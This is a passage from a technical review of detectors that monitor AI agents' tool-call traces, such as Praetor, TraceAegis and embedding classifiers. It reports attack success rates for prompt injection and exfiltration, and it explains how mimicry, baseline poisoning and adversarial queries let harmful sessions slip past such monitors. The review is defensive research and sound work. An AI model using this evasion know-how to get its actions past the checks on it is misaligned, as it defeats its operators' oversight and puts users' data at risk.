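| Content embeddings | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With metadata, the classifier lost most of its apparent ability to detect attacks when the tasks were new. Zavrak attributes this to the classifier memorising which tools and arguments go with which task. For example, if the training data include normal runs of a task that sets an alarm for seven o'clock, a classifier can learn the hash of those arguments and treat any other hash as an attack, which doesn't help it with a task it has never encountered. The 0.640 figure is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs.

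A random split could help a nearest-neighbour detector in the same way, because each test session would have close neighbours from its own task. An operator might reasonably expect results like those in the first column if the agent repeats a fixed set of tasks, but should expect results closer to those in the second if users keep inventing new tasks.

New tasks don't always cause such a drop. Abbasi and colleagues trained a classifier on counts of tool names from another benchmark, and its AUROC was 0.777 on the ordinary split and 0.788 on new tasks. Tasks within each of that benchmark's domains share one set of tools, so a new task brings no unfamiliar ones.

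Content embeddings gave even better results with a simpler method. Zavrak took the mean and the maximum of each embedding coordinate over all the calls in a session, which gives one vector of 1,536 numbers, and trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on these vectors. On new tasks, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.975, with a recall of 92.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. The best graph network and logistic regression on the combined vectors both reached an AUROC of 0.917, so the connections between calls added little.

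Recall also varied with the kind of attack. In one run of the best graph network, it was 87% when the attacker altered both arguments and results, 82% for results alone and 37% for arguments alone. Replacing one file path or document number with another barely changes the embedding of the arguments. The leak in session 4 of the mail assistant, where only the recipient differs, would be hard to detect for the same reason.

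These results may be optimistic, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model, glm-4-flash, while the benign ones came from eight. Zavrak checked that metadata could not identify the model, but the classifier might have used glm-4-flash's writing style, which content embeddings could capture. Results were much worse on a second data set, ATBench, which has about 500 benign and 500 attacked sessions and 2,084 different tools. The best AUROC was 0.784, even without holding out tasks, and the median session had only two or three calls. Short sessions were easier for Trajectory Guard, so length alone doesn't determine how hard detection is.

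### Why labels make combined vectors work

The detectors Advani tested on averaged embeddings had little success, whereas Zavrak's classifiers did well with a similar representation. The most important difference is probably that Zavrak's classifiers were trained on labelled attacks.

The earlier arithmetic shows how labels could help. In a 20-step session, one wrong step moved the average by 0.05, compared with a normal variation of 0.22. That variation is the total across all the vector's dimensions. If it is spread evenly over 384 dimensions, it is only about 0.011 along any one direction. A classifier trained on labelled attacks can learn which direction matters and measure only along it, where a shift of 0.05 is more than four times the normal variation. A detector that measures distance from the centre combines all 384 dimensions, so the same shift raises the typical distance only from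 0.224 to 0.229, which is easy to miss.

This advantage depends on attacks moving the average in a consistent direction. It may not extend to a new kind of attack, which is the usual weakness of misuse detection.

The two studies also differ in their vectors and their anomalies, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap is due to labels. Zavrak's vectors include the maximum of each coordinate, which preserves an extreme value from a single step, and the results of tool calls, which attackers had often falsified.

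*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test because it compares 25 detectors on the same data. Groups of agents solved puzzles modelled on escape rooms, with no attackers involved, and the detectors had to find the steps at which an agent had made a mistake.

| Information available to the detector | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Examples known to be normal | 0.70 |
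| Labels for 5% of the anomalies | 0.80 |
| Labels for all training data | 0.88 |

In the first group, only language models asked to judge the steps did better than chance. The detectors scored single steps, so dilution across a session is unlikely to explain why labels helped so much. Ma and colleagues suggest that agents' mistakes often look plausible on their own and can be recognized only from their meaning or consequences.

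Labelling sessions takes a lot of work, and an operator may have no attacks to label. In a separate experiment on RAS-Eval, Zavrak's graph network had an AUROC of 0.58 with 1% of the labels, 0.80 with 10% (roughly 300 attacked sessions) and 0.94 with all of them. Zavrak also tried pretraining the network on unlabelled benign sessions, but this did not reduce the number of labels it needed.

Neither Advani nor Zavrak tested a nearest-neighbour search on session vectors. A detector that combined Zavrak's content embeddings with a baseline of normal sessions might do better than the ones Advani tried, but their results don't show whether it would.

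### When one tool does most of the work

Tool names carry even less information for coding agents than they did in Zavrak's data. Coding agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs commands written as text. SyFI TraceLab, the website for the data Zhu and colleagues collected, covers a larger set of 743,819 tool calls, 57% of which were shell commands. Three tools accounted for about 85% of calls in each of the two agents.

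Claude Code's shell tool, Bash, can search a file, delete it or send it to another computer, and the trace shows the same tool name each time. A stide-style record of normal sessions would soon contain long runs of Bash calls, so an attack that used only Bash would match them.

The commands themselves are more informative. SyFI TraceLab identifies 1,235 different programs in them, and most of the work is searching and reading files. To protect privacy, the project reduces each command to the names of its programs and the symbols that join them, so "git status && grep x file | head -10" becomes "git && grep | head". A detector that used these shortened commands in place of tool names would detect when an agent that normally only reads files started a program for sending them elsewhere. It would still miss a familiar program reading the wrong file, because the shortened commands leave out the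 arguments.

A baseline of shortened commands would also be specific to one agent. Claude Code runs an average of 5.6 programs per command and often searches files with grep, while Codex averages 1.5 and relies more on sed, so one agent's normal work could look anomalous against the other's baseline. Claude Code's baseline would probably also take more sessions to build, because its commands combine more programs.

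The pattern of calls can still be useful when the work is regular. Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, tested this on 656 runs of agents built on Anthropic's Claude models and presented the results at its conference in June 2026. It compared each run with a baseline of clean runs, using only the number, order and variety of tool calls. Datadog reports that this method identified misbehavior with 100% precision on well-defined tasks but failed on vague ones.

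These are Datadog's own findings, and its summary of the talk doesn't give the number of tasks or the recall. A detector with 100% precision can still miss most of the misbehavior. Datadog says that 30% of the misaligned runs looked completely normal until it compared their outputs with those of other runs. That comparison is practical when an agent repeats a task with a predictable result, but much harder for the vague tasks on which the call patterns had already failed.

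## Praetor: allowing only recorded tool sequences and similar arguments

Datadog's results suggest that the order of tool calls is most informative when an agent's tasks are well defined. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a firewall for such agents. Praetor turns verified normal traces into rules about which tool may follow which, and with what arguments. If a call breaks these rules, Praetor blocks it before the tool runs. Praetor is only partly a similarity detector, because most of its rules are exact. It uses similarity only for arguments that contain free text, and it has no anomaly score for a whole session.

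### From traces to an automaton

A finite automaton is a set of states with permitted moves between them. It is deterministic if each input leads to at most one next state. In Praetor, a state consists of the agent's latest tool call and the names of up to three calls before it. Praetor reads the normal traces, creates a state for each distinct combination, and records every move from one state to the next.

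Session 1 of the mail assistant produces a start state and five others.

| State | Latest call | Calls before it | Permitted next call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | search_mail |
| 1 | search_mail | None | read_mail |
| 2 | read_mail | search_mail | read_mail |
| 3 | read_mail | search_mail, read_mail | draft_reply |
| 4 | draft_reply | search_mail, read_mail, read_mail | send_mail |
| 5 | send_mail | read_mail, read_mail, draft_reply | None |

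With this automaton in place, the other sessions end as follows.

| Session | Order of calls only | Order and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (one message read) | Praetor blocks draft_reply in state 2 | The same |
| 3 (contacts exported) | Praetor blocks list_contacts in state 2 | The same |
| 4 (reply sent to a stranger) | Praetor allows every call | Praetor blocks send_mail if the recipient must match a recorded address |

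In session 3, Praetor stops the agent before it lists the contacts. Session 2 is harmless, but Praetor stops it too. A blocked call returns an error to the agent and leaves the session in the same state, so the agent can try something else. In session 2, it could read the same message again, which would move the session to state 3 and let it draft the reply.

Each move depends on the next call and the four calls before it. So once a session is under way, checking the order is the same as looking up each window of five calls in a stide-style record and stopping at the first window that is missing from it.

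The automaton can allow repetition, but only if the baseline contains enough of it. Suppose the baseline also included a session in which the assistant read five messages in a row. The fourth and fifth reads would produce the same state, because each follows three other reads, so Praetor would record a move from that state to itself. It would then accept any session with four or more reads, but still block sessions with one or three.

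Praetor also removes states with fewer than three recorded outgoing moves, because so few observations give unreliable limits on arguments. Taken literally, this rule would delete the last state of every session, so the example omits the rule.

### Limits on each argument

Praetor sets separate argument limits for every move, so send_mail can have different limits after a drafted reply than after a calendar search. For each move, it collects the recorded values of each argument and handles them according to their type.

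1. For a number, it records the smallest and largest values and widens the range by a fixed fraction of each. With a margin of 10%, recorded payments of 20 to 500 would give a permitted range of 18 to 550.
2. For a category, such as a priority level, it records the exact set of values and accepts no others.
3. For free text, it computes an embedding of each recorded value, averages the embeddings and scales the average to length 1. It accepts a new text that is close enough to this centre.
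4. For an argument whose name matches a list of sensitive patterns, such as any name ending in "_path", it skips the embedding and requires an exact match with a recorded value.

If the recorded embeddings are e_1 to e_m and their centre is c, the permitted distance for free text is

r = max over j of (1 − cos(e_j, c)) + ε

Praetor accepts a new text with embedding e if 1 − cos(e, c) ≤ r. Dang uses ε = 0.05. The most unusual recorded value determines the limit r, so the operator does not choose a false-positive rate. Setting the threshold at a quantile of held-out scores would let the operator choose one.

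Measuring from a single centre can also make the limit loose. Suppose an argument has two recorded values whose embeddings are at right angles. Their centre is 45 degrees from each, a cosine distance of 0.29, so with a margin of 0.05 the limit r is 0.34. A new text halfway between the two would be at distance 0 from the centre and pass, although its similarity to either recorded value is only 0.71. A nearest-neighbour check with the same margin would reject it, because its distance to the closer recorded value is 0.29.

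For session 4, the result depends on how the operator classifies the recipient argument. Exact matching blocks the stranger's address, but it also blocks a legitimate first message to a new client. If Praetor treats the address as free text, which unfamiliar addresses pass depends on the embedding model, and one that closely resembles a colleague's might. Exact matching is therefore safer for recipients, but the operator has to list the recipient as a sensitive argument.

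*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a related firewall that tracks where each argument came from. It distinguishes values in the user's prompt from values the agent read in a tool's output, and trusted outputs from untrusted ones. This could help distinguish the new client from the stranger if the user typed the client's address and the stranger's address appeared only in an email.

### Work before and during a session

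Praetor does most of its computation before the agent starts. For a customer-service agent with 15 tools and 500 normal traces, it took about 12 seconds to build an automaton with 450 states and 620 transitions, which takes up 85 kilobytes.

During a session, a gateway between the agent and its tools tracks the current state. When the agent makes a call, the gateway looks up the combination of state and tool name in a hash table. This takes constant time, regardless of the number of states, the size of the baseline or the length of the session. If the table contains that combination, the gateway checks the arguments, which takes only a comparison with each limit for numbers and another lookup for categories.

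Free text takes longer because the gateway runs the embedding model on it. Running the model accounts for about 1.6 milliseconds of the median 2.2-millisecond delay per call. The delay stayed between 2.2 and 2.6 milliseconds for agents with 10, 100 and 500 tools.

### Attacks on five kinds of agent

Dang tested Praetor on scenarios from Agent Security Bench (ASB), a public collection of agents, tools and attacks. Three of the agents had structured jobs, while the travel planner and the research agent had more open-ended ones. Each agent faced 1,000 attempts at each of five kinds of attack. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the malicious action.

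| Agent | Indirect injection | Multi-step exfiltration | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2.6% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Database administration | 3.5% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Operating-system automation | 5.9% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Travel planner | 12.4% | 4.5% | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 18.2% | 6.8% | 12.6% |

*Attack success rate with Praetor.*

The average over the five agents is 5.6%. Indirect injection, which relies on planted instructions, was the most successful attack on every agent. In multi-step exfiltration, the attacker gets the agent to gather data and send it out over several calls. Praetor does best against this attack because normal work rarely contains the sequence of calls the attack requires.

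The open-ended agents did worse because their normal traces branch more. With the same number of training traces, the research agent's automaton had 1,120 states and 1,650 moves, compared with 450 and 620 for customer service. Each additional route is another permitted sequence that an attacker can use. In the customer-service automaton, a state permits only 1.8 of the 15 tools on average.

Dang also ran the attacks on the three structured agents with other defences in place. PromptArmor uses a language model to filter the agent's inputs. Aegis, which is unrelated to TraceAegis, scans tool calls for 22 known patterns, removes personal data, and compares the frequency of events with their frequency over the previous seven days.

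| Defence | Indirect injection | Multi-step exfiltration | All five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| PromptArmor | 15.0% | 75.0% | 32.9% |
| Aegis | 12.0% | 35.0% | 12.8% |
| Praetor | 4.0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Praetor and Aegis | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% |

*Average attack success rate for the three structured agents.*

Praetor reduced the number of successful attacks by about 97% compared with no defence. The 2.2% slightly understates the share it missed, because about a fifth of the attacks failed even with no defence. Aegis was also slower, with a median delay that rose from 8.2 milliseconds for ten tools to 65 milliseconds for 500 tools.

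The comparison includes no other detector that tracks sequences. Dang wanted to test Trajectory Guard but could not obtain its code. A plain store of call windows, as in stide, would have been easy to build, and without one the results don't show how much the automaton improves on that method.

### Normal traces from one collection, attacks from another

The normal traces came from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use examples, and the attacks came from ASB. Even without attacks, the two collections may differ in their tools, argument formats and wording. An automaton built from ToolBench could therefore block an ASB trace because of these differences, whether or not the trace is harmful.

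Abbasi and colleagues list this mismatch in their audit of detector evaluations, and also warn that a model can separate two classes using a cue unrelated to the behavior of interest. Praetor's attack success rate is probably too optimistic for this reason, though nobody knows by how much. Running ASB's harmless tasks through the same automaton would help show how much. If Praetor blocked most of them, its low attack success rate would be weak evidence that it recognizes attacks.

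Dang's breakdown of why exfiltration attempts failed partly addresses the concern. For customer service, 42% of the blocked attempts used a tool that never appeared in the normal traces. An operator could have blocked these by removing the unused tools from the agent. The other 58% used tools from the normal traces, but in an order that had not been recorded. For the research agent, which had 64 tools, 92% of blocked attempts involved familiar tools. A list of permitted tools would not have blocked the attempts that used familiar tools, but an unfamiliar order can also come from a difference between the collections.

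### Harmless tasks that fail

To measure false alarms, Dang built the automaton from 400 ToolBench traces and tested it on another 100. Two of the 100 tasks failed because Praetor blocked a call they needed. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval for this failure rate runs from 0.2% to 7%.

This benign task failure rate differs from a false-positive rate. Praetor blocked 12 legitimate calls in the 100 traces, so between two and 12 harmless sessions raised an alarm. About two thirds of the blocked calls belonged to rare sequences, and the others had slightly unusual arguments. With 5,000 traces in the baseline, the task failure rate fell to 0.2%, while the attack success rate for structured agents stayed low, at 2.6%. Dang recommends collecting about that many traces before turning on blocking.

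Remembering more calls has the same drawback as lengthening stide's windows.

| Earlier calls in each state | Attack success rate | Benign task failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 7.1% |

With only two earlier calls, the attack success rate was 8.5%. Three is a reasonable choice for these agents, but the best number for another agent would depend on its traces.

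Dang then replaced 20% of the agent's tools, chosen at random, without updating the automaton. The task failure rate rose to 24%. It fell to 3.8% after a person approved 350 of the new sequences and Praetor added them. Dang estimates that the review would take 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. An operator who changes tools every few weeks would have to repeat this work each time, and the agent would be unreliable until the work was finished.

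Automatic updates would take less work, but an attacker could repeat a malicious sequence until Praetor classified it as normal. To keep attacks out of the original baseline, Dang recommends recording it in a closed test environment with prompts the operator writes for the purpose. However, these prompts may leave out much of what real users ask for, which would cause more false alarms.

### TraceAegis: units of work and their conditions

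TraceAegis, by Liu and colleagues, also relies on rules rather than similarity, but it allows more variation in the order of calls than Praetor does.

TraceAegis begins by assigning each tool a level, based on the tool's earliest position in the normal traces and on which tools come before it. In the clinic agent, the tool that lists symptom keywords is on the top level, the one that recommends departments is below it, and the departments share the level below that. Tools on the same level are interchangeable. It then splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. A visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order, gives one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.

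This procedure puts both reads in session 1 of the mail assistant on the same level. The session becomes two identical units: search_mail, read_mail, draft_reply, send_mail. Session 2 becomes one such unit, so TraceAegis would accept it, whereas Praetor blocks it. Session 3 contains unrecorded tools, so TraceAegis would flag it.

For units that have occurred before, TraceAegis checks whether the arguments and results make sense together. A language model reads the normal examples of each unit and writes a rule summarising the conditions under which it occurred. If patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms as reasons to go there. For a new trace, a language model judges whether the conditions match the rule in meaning, so "chest discomfort" can match "chest pain". TraceAegis could catch session 4 only if the rule for sending mail included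 something about who normally receives it.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each scenario has 1,300 normal traces and 300 anomalous ones. Half of the anomalies break the usual order of tool calls, and half follow a familiar order but contain actions that are wrong in meaning, such as sending a request for a service to the equipment division. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging traces without its rules.

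| Language model | Clinic, model alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-001 | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

*F1 scores.*

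TraceAegis improved every model's score. In the purchasing scenario, it caught all 150 order anomalies with every model, but between 64 and 130 of the 150 semantic anomalies, depending on the model. When Liu and colleagues stopped splitting traces into units, the F1 score in the clinic scenario fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B.

About half the traces in the test sets were anomalous, so the F1 scores are higher than they would be in ordinary use. The best result for the clinic implies that TraceAegis flagged about ten of 300 normal traces, or 3.3%. If only one trace in 100 were anomalous, the same detector would have a precision of about 23%.

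Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. An internal team planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such disturbances. This is a recall of 94.3%, which the group reports as accuracy, and they give no false-positive rate for the exercise.

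### Exact rules or a graded distance

An exact rule gives a specific reason for each block. In session 2, Praetor's log would show that the agent tried to call draft_reply after a search and a single read, and that no normal trace contains this step. An investigator can see at once that the call is harmless and approve it. A nearest-neighbour detector can show the closest normal session, but it doesn't explain why its threshold allows a distance of 1.4 but not 1.6.

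But exact rules cannot rank the sessions they reject. Praetor blocks both session 2 and session 3, while the edit count scores session 3 higher, so an operator can investigate it first. A graded score needs a threshold, though, which the operator has to maintain as the agent's work changes. Praetor also needs thresholds for free text and rare states, but not for its check on the order of calls.

The choice of states also determines how strict an exact rule is. *Automata from agent traces* (Cho et al., 2026) merges similar states until one small automaton covers a whole collection of traces. Across 12 public data sets, the automata had only 7 to 43 states and reproduced unseen traces almost perfectly. Such an automaton would probably reject few harmless routes, but it might also accept many harmful ones. Cho and colleagues used the automata to predict an agent's next step and catch failing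 runs, not to detect attacks.

The harm from each kind of error depends on when the check happens. Praetor checks a call before it runs, so it can stop an email that nobody could recall, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. TraceAegis reviews a finished trace, so it can consider the results of every call, and a false alarm takes up only an investigator's time. However, it can't stop the email from being sent. *Agent-Sentry* reduces the disruption from false alarms by blocking only calls that take an action, so it would block an unfamiliar payment but allow an unfamiliar search.

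Exact rules suit an agent with one role, a stable set of tools and a procedure that its operator could almost write down, such as handling support tickets or routine database maintenance. They are most useful when a single wrong call could do lasting damage. An operator can test whether an agent is regular enough for exact rules by running the automaton for a few weeks without blocking anything, then counting the harmless sessions it would have stopped.

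Scoring tool sequences by their distance from recorded ones, and reviewing unusual ones later, suits travel planning, research and other work in which a new sequence is often legitimate. Coding agents are difficult both for this approach and for one that allows only recorded sequences. Most of their calls go to a shell, so the decision would depend on the check of the command's text. Requiring an exact match there would block most new commands, while comparing embeddings could let harmful ones through.

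## Mimicry: harmful activity that resembles the baseline

A similarity detector accepts anything close enough to its baseline, so it can let through a harmful shell command, tool sequence, prompt or whole session. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their activity within the accepted range, and some can also change that range.

### The accepted region

For a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold θ, the accepted region is

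A = {x : d(x, b_k(x)) ≤ θ}

With k = 1, A contains everything within distance θ of a baseline item, whether or not it is harmful. If a harmful session lies inside A, a faster or more exact search will only confirm that it is there.

With a lower threshold, a detector can flag a harmful session that differs slightly from normal work, but it still can't distinguish a harmful session from a normal one if their representations are identical. The mail assistant's session 4, in which the reply goes to a stranger, has the same list of tool names as session 1. Any detector that reads only that list must give both sessions the same score, so it can't flag session 4 without also flagging session 1. This is true whether it uses stored windows, a hidden Markov model or a classifier trained on labelled attacks.

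For the other sessions, the result depends on the threshold. This table uses the edit count between lists of tool names, with session 1 as the baseline.

| Threshold | False alarms | Harmful sessions the detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Session 2 | Session 4 |
| At least 1 but below 2 | None | Session 4 |
| 2 or more | None | Sessions 3 and 4 |

With embeddings, a small change in the threshold can greatly change how much the detector accepts. If normal vectors vary in 20 independent directions, a 10% larger radius multiplies the accepted volume around each baseline item by 1.1^20, or about 6.7. Much of that added volume may contain no realistic session, so the risk could grow by much less.

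A more varied baseline also enlarges the accepted region. Suppose a client emails to ask for a list of project contacts, and the assistant exports and sends it. This legitimate session has the same tool names as the theft in session 3. If the operator adds it to the baseline, the theft will score 0, but leaving it out means that every such request will raise a false alarm. Praetor's results fit this pattern, since attacks succeeded far more often against the research agent, whose normal work was varied, than against the customer-service agent.

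In 2002, Wagner and Soto showed that attackers could modify attacks on Unix programs so that system-call monitors such as stide would not flag them. Researchers later found similar weaknesses in detectors based on provenance graphs, which record how programs, files and network connections affect one another.

### Three problems with different remedies

In mimicry, the attacker makes harmful activity resemble a fixed baseline. In contamination, also called poisoning, the attacker feeds the detector activity that gradually changes the baseline, so that a later attack looks normal. An attacker who controls a quantity that the detector measures can also change the score without changing what the agent does.

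*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) describes a related tactic, the "red herring" attack, in which the attacker sends junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off. A very strict threshold makes this attack easier, so an operator can't solve mimicry just by tightening the threshold.

### Quantities that an outsider controls

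The operator decides which tools the mail assistant has, but a stranger can write an email that the assistant reads. The email enters the trace as the result of a read_mail call, so the stranger controls that text and any number the detector computes from it. The stranger has less control over the order of later calls, which also depends on how the agent responds.

In the October 2026 audit, Abbasi and colleagues cut a detector's recall from 0.771 to 0.033 by changing one quantity that an outsider controls. The detector was trained on labelled attacks, so it was not a similarity detector. They tested only the detector's scores, so the altered attacks might not have worked on a real agent. The same change slightly raised recall on another benchmark, so the quantity probably reflected how the first benchmark's data was generated and was a poor guide to hijacked agents in general.

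A similarity detector has the same weakness if its distance depends on a quantity the attacker controls. Abbasi and colleagues recommend changing the cues an attacker controls and measuring the effect. An operator could do this with recorded sessions and remove any quantity that influences the score too much, but removing it may also discard useful information. MCPShield, for example, caught more attacks that altered tool results than attacks that altered only arguments.

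### Baselines that update themselves

An agent's work changes, so an operator may want the detector to learn from new sessions. If the detector adds every session it accepts to its baseline, outsiders can influence that baseline without access to the stored data. Kloft and Laskov studied this problem for a centroid detector, which averages its normal examples and accepts anything within a fixed radius of that centre. Each item it accepts and learns from moves the centre slightly.

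The size of the movement depends on whether the detector forgets old data. Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint of the same paper measures the movement D in radii. If the detector started with n examples and keeps everything, i malicious items can move the centre by at most

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If it keeps only n examples and replaces an old one each time, the worst-case movement is D = i/n. For a detector with 1,000 initial examples, the attacker needs about this many items:

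| Movement of the centre | The detector keeps all data | The detector keeps 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,090 | 3,000 |

Keeping everything makes contamination much harder because each new item has less effect on the average. It also makes the detector slow to learn legitimate changes, and learning them is the reason for updating it. When Kloft and Laskov simulated replacing the stored item most similar to the new one, a rule that preserves variety, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of malicious items. With high-dimensional data, it moved even faster than under the simpler replacement rules.

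These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the detector keeps learning from everyone else's normal activity, the expected movement never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the activity can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii, and one who supplies 20% can move it by at most 0.25. These limits hold however long the attack lasts, because legitimate activity keeps pulling the centre back.

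This protection weakens if the centre moves far enough that the detector starts rejecting honest activity, because the attacker then supplies a larger share of what it learns from. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false-positive rate. If the rate exceeds α, the detector returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating. The expected movement is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

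With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is about 0.06 radii, only slightly more than before. To estimate the false-positive rate reliably, they suggest holding new data for, say, 24 hours before using it to update the detector.

They checked these limits with 2,950 harmless web requests and 20 types of attack. Depending on the type, the attacker would have needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, the attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2% failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The predictions were therefore close for this detector, but all the attacks started within 0.18 radii of the boundary. An attack that started farther away would have needed a larger share.

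An attacker could more easily supply 15% of the messages to a small firm's mail assistant than 15% of the traffic on a busy website. The assistant's operator could limit how many new baseline sessions come from any one sender, although this would help less if the attacker used many addresses.

A nearest-neighbour detector lacks the protection these formulas describe, because it has no average for old data to hold in place. With k = 1, each session added to the baseline extends the accepted region around that session, even if the baseline already contains a million others. A larger k helps, but a determined attacker could supply the extra examples it requires.

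### Adversarial queries to a hash search

LSH has a separate weakness when someone can choose queries after seeing earlier answers. Its usual guarantee is that, for any fixed query, the search finds a near neighbour with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of hash functions. This guarantee assumes that queries do not depend on earlier answers. Once the operator has chosen the functions, the search may always fail on certain queries, and the answers can help someone find one.

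*On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler, 2024) proves that this search can be fast. The proof covers strings of bits compared by Hamming distance, and it requires a stored item well separated from all the others. An adversary who knows the stored data can then find a query close to that item for which LSH returns nothing. The number of queries needed grows as log(cr) · log(1/δ), where r is the distance within which LSH should find a neighbour and cr is the largest distance at which it may return one. Random guessing needs about 1/δ queries. If δ is one in a million, 1/δ is a million and log(1/δ) is about 20, though the formula leaves out constant factors.

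Kapralov and colleagues call a missed neighbour a false negative because the search overlooks a stored item. In a detector that stores benign items, however, a missed neighbour causes a false alarm rather than a missed attack. Rare legitimate tasks would be most at risk because they have no close neighbours in the baseline.

An attacker could still use such queries to overwhelm an operator with false alarms. Running a full search before each alarm would prevent this but would take more computation. A missed neighbour would be more serious for a detector that stores known attacks, because it could let an attack through.

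Accidental matches can hide an attack, but Kapralov and colleagues' result does not cover them because the search they study checks the true distance before returning an item. ACE has no such check, and their proof does not establish how easily an adversary could find accidental matches in ACE.

### Recording arguments and data flow

A detector can distinguish session 4 from session 1 only if it records something that differs between them, such as the recipient. Recording the recipient causes more false alarms about legitimate messages to new clients and puts more private information in the records.

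Tracking where each address came from, as *Agent-Sentry* does, can reduce these false alarms. But a legitimate reply also takes its recipient from an incoming email, so a rule against all addresses found in emails would block it. The operator might instead compare the recipient with the sender of the message the assistant is answering.

Zavrak's experiments are some evidence for recording more, since the classifiers did much better on new tasks with the content of calls than with metadata. But the classifiers were trained on labelled attacks, and even the best graph network missed most attacks that changed only the arguments. Recording an argument helps only if the distance function gives enough weight to the change that makes the call harmful.

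### Secret randomisation in Anagram

In 2006 Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, tried to make mimicry harder by keeping part of a detector's test secret. Their detector inspects network packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. It records every distinct run of n bytes in normal traffic, much as stide records windows of system calls. The score of a new packet is the share of its runs that are missing from the record:

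score = N_new / T

Here N_new is the number of unrecorded runs and T is the total. To save memory, Anagram keeps the record in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits that can misclassify a new run as recorded but never a recorded run as new. An optional second filter holds runs from known attacks, which adds some misuse detection.

In tests on traffic from a university web server, Anagram used runs of five bytes and caught every attack, with a false-positive rate of about 0.006% of packets. Wang and colleagues then adapted a mimicry worm to resemble the site's normal traffic. Anagram still detected every version, because at least 15–20% of the runs in the worm's packets remained unfamiliar, but the false-positive rate rose to about 0.1% in the worst case.

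Familiar content can still dilute the score, so the group added a secret random division of each packet. Anagram scores the parts separately and uses the highest score:

score = max over i of N_new,i / T_i

An attacker who doesn't know how packets are divided can't be sure that every part will look normal. Dividing packets byte by byte worked poorly because it broke up runs of bytes, so each piece had to contain at least ten consecutive bytes. Parts of very unequal size also caused more false positives.

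Over ten random divisions, the false-positive rate was similar on average to the rate without randomisation, but it varied more, especially for short runs. Randomisation added little computation, much less than an earlier approach that trained a separate model for each part. These tests are better evidence of randomisation's drawbacks than of its benefit, because Wang and colleagues used the same ordinary attacks as before and did not test an attacker trying to defeat the random division.

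An agent's operator could similarly choose in secret which parts of a session to score separately. But many sessions are too short to divide, and secrecy can't add information that the trace lacks. If the trace contains only tool names, every selection from session 4 will match the same selection from session 1.

Kloft and Laskov assume that an attacker knows the algorithm and the trained model, following the principle that security should not depend on a secret design. A random division is more like a password than a secret design, because the operator can replace it if it leaks.

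### Vetted updates and limited permissions

A person can review new sessions before they enter the baseline. This takes time, as Dang's estimate for Praetor shows. The reviewer also needs enough information to recognise harm. A reviewer who saw only tool names would approve session 4.

Wang and colleagues suggest automatically checking the outcome of each request to decide whether the detector should learn from it. For example, the detector shouldn't learn from a request that made the server return an error. They acknowledge that some malicious training data would produce an ordinary response and pass this check.

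Permission limits work even when the detector fails. If the mail assistant can send messages only to approved addresses, the leak in session 4 can't happen, however normal the session looks. The limit also blocks legitimate messages to new clients until someone approves their addresses.

Removing unused tools takes fewer resources but is less effective. In Dang's test of the customer-service agent, it would have stopped fewer than half of the exfiltration attempts that Praetor blocked.

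### A second detector with different signals

Two detectors protect better than one only if they miss different attacks. Suppose each catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent. Investigating every alert from either one would catch 96% of attacks and produce false alarms on about 2% of harmless sessions. But if both rely on tool names, an attack that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the second detector will add little.

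Dang's results suggest that even rather different defences overlap somewhat. If Aegis had been as effective against the attacks that got past Praetor as it was on its own, the two together would have reduced the attack success rate on structured agents to about 0.36%. The actual rate was 0.8%, still well below the rate with Praetor alone.

Wang and colleagues propose using a lightweight detector, Anagram, to decide which traffic needs closer inspection. Anagram would send suspicious requests to a separate, slower server that monitors the program's behavior in detail. This server would still answer legitimate requests, so a false positive would cause only a delay. Anagram could therefore use an extremely low threshold, which Wang and colleagues estimate would flag 10% to 25% of all packets.

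If the monitored server takes 20% longer per request, sending it 5% of the traffic raises the average delay by 1%, and sending it 25% raises the delay by 5%. Wang and colleagues say that about 10% of traffic would keep the increase to 1%, but their formula gives 2%.

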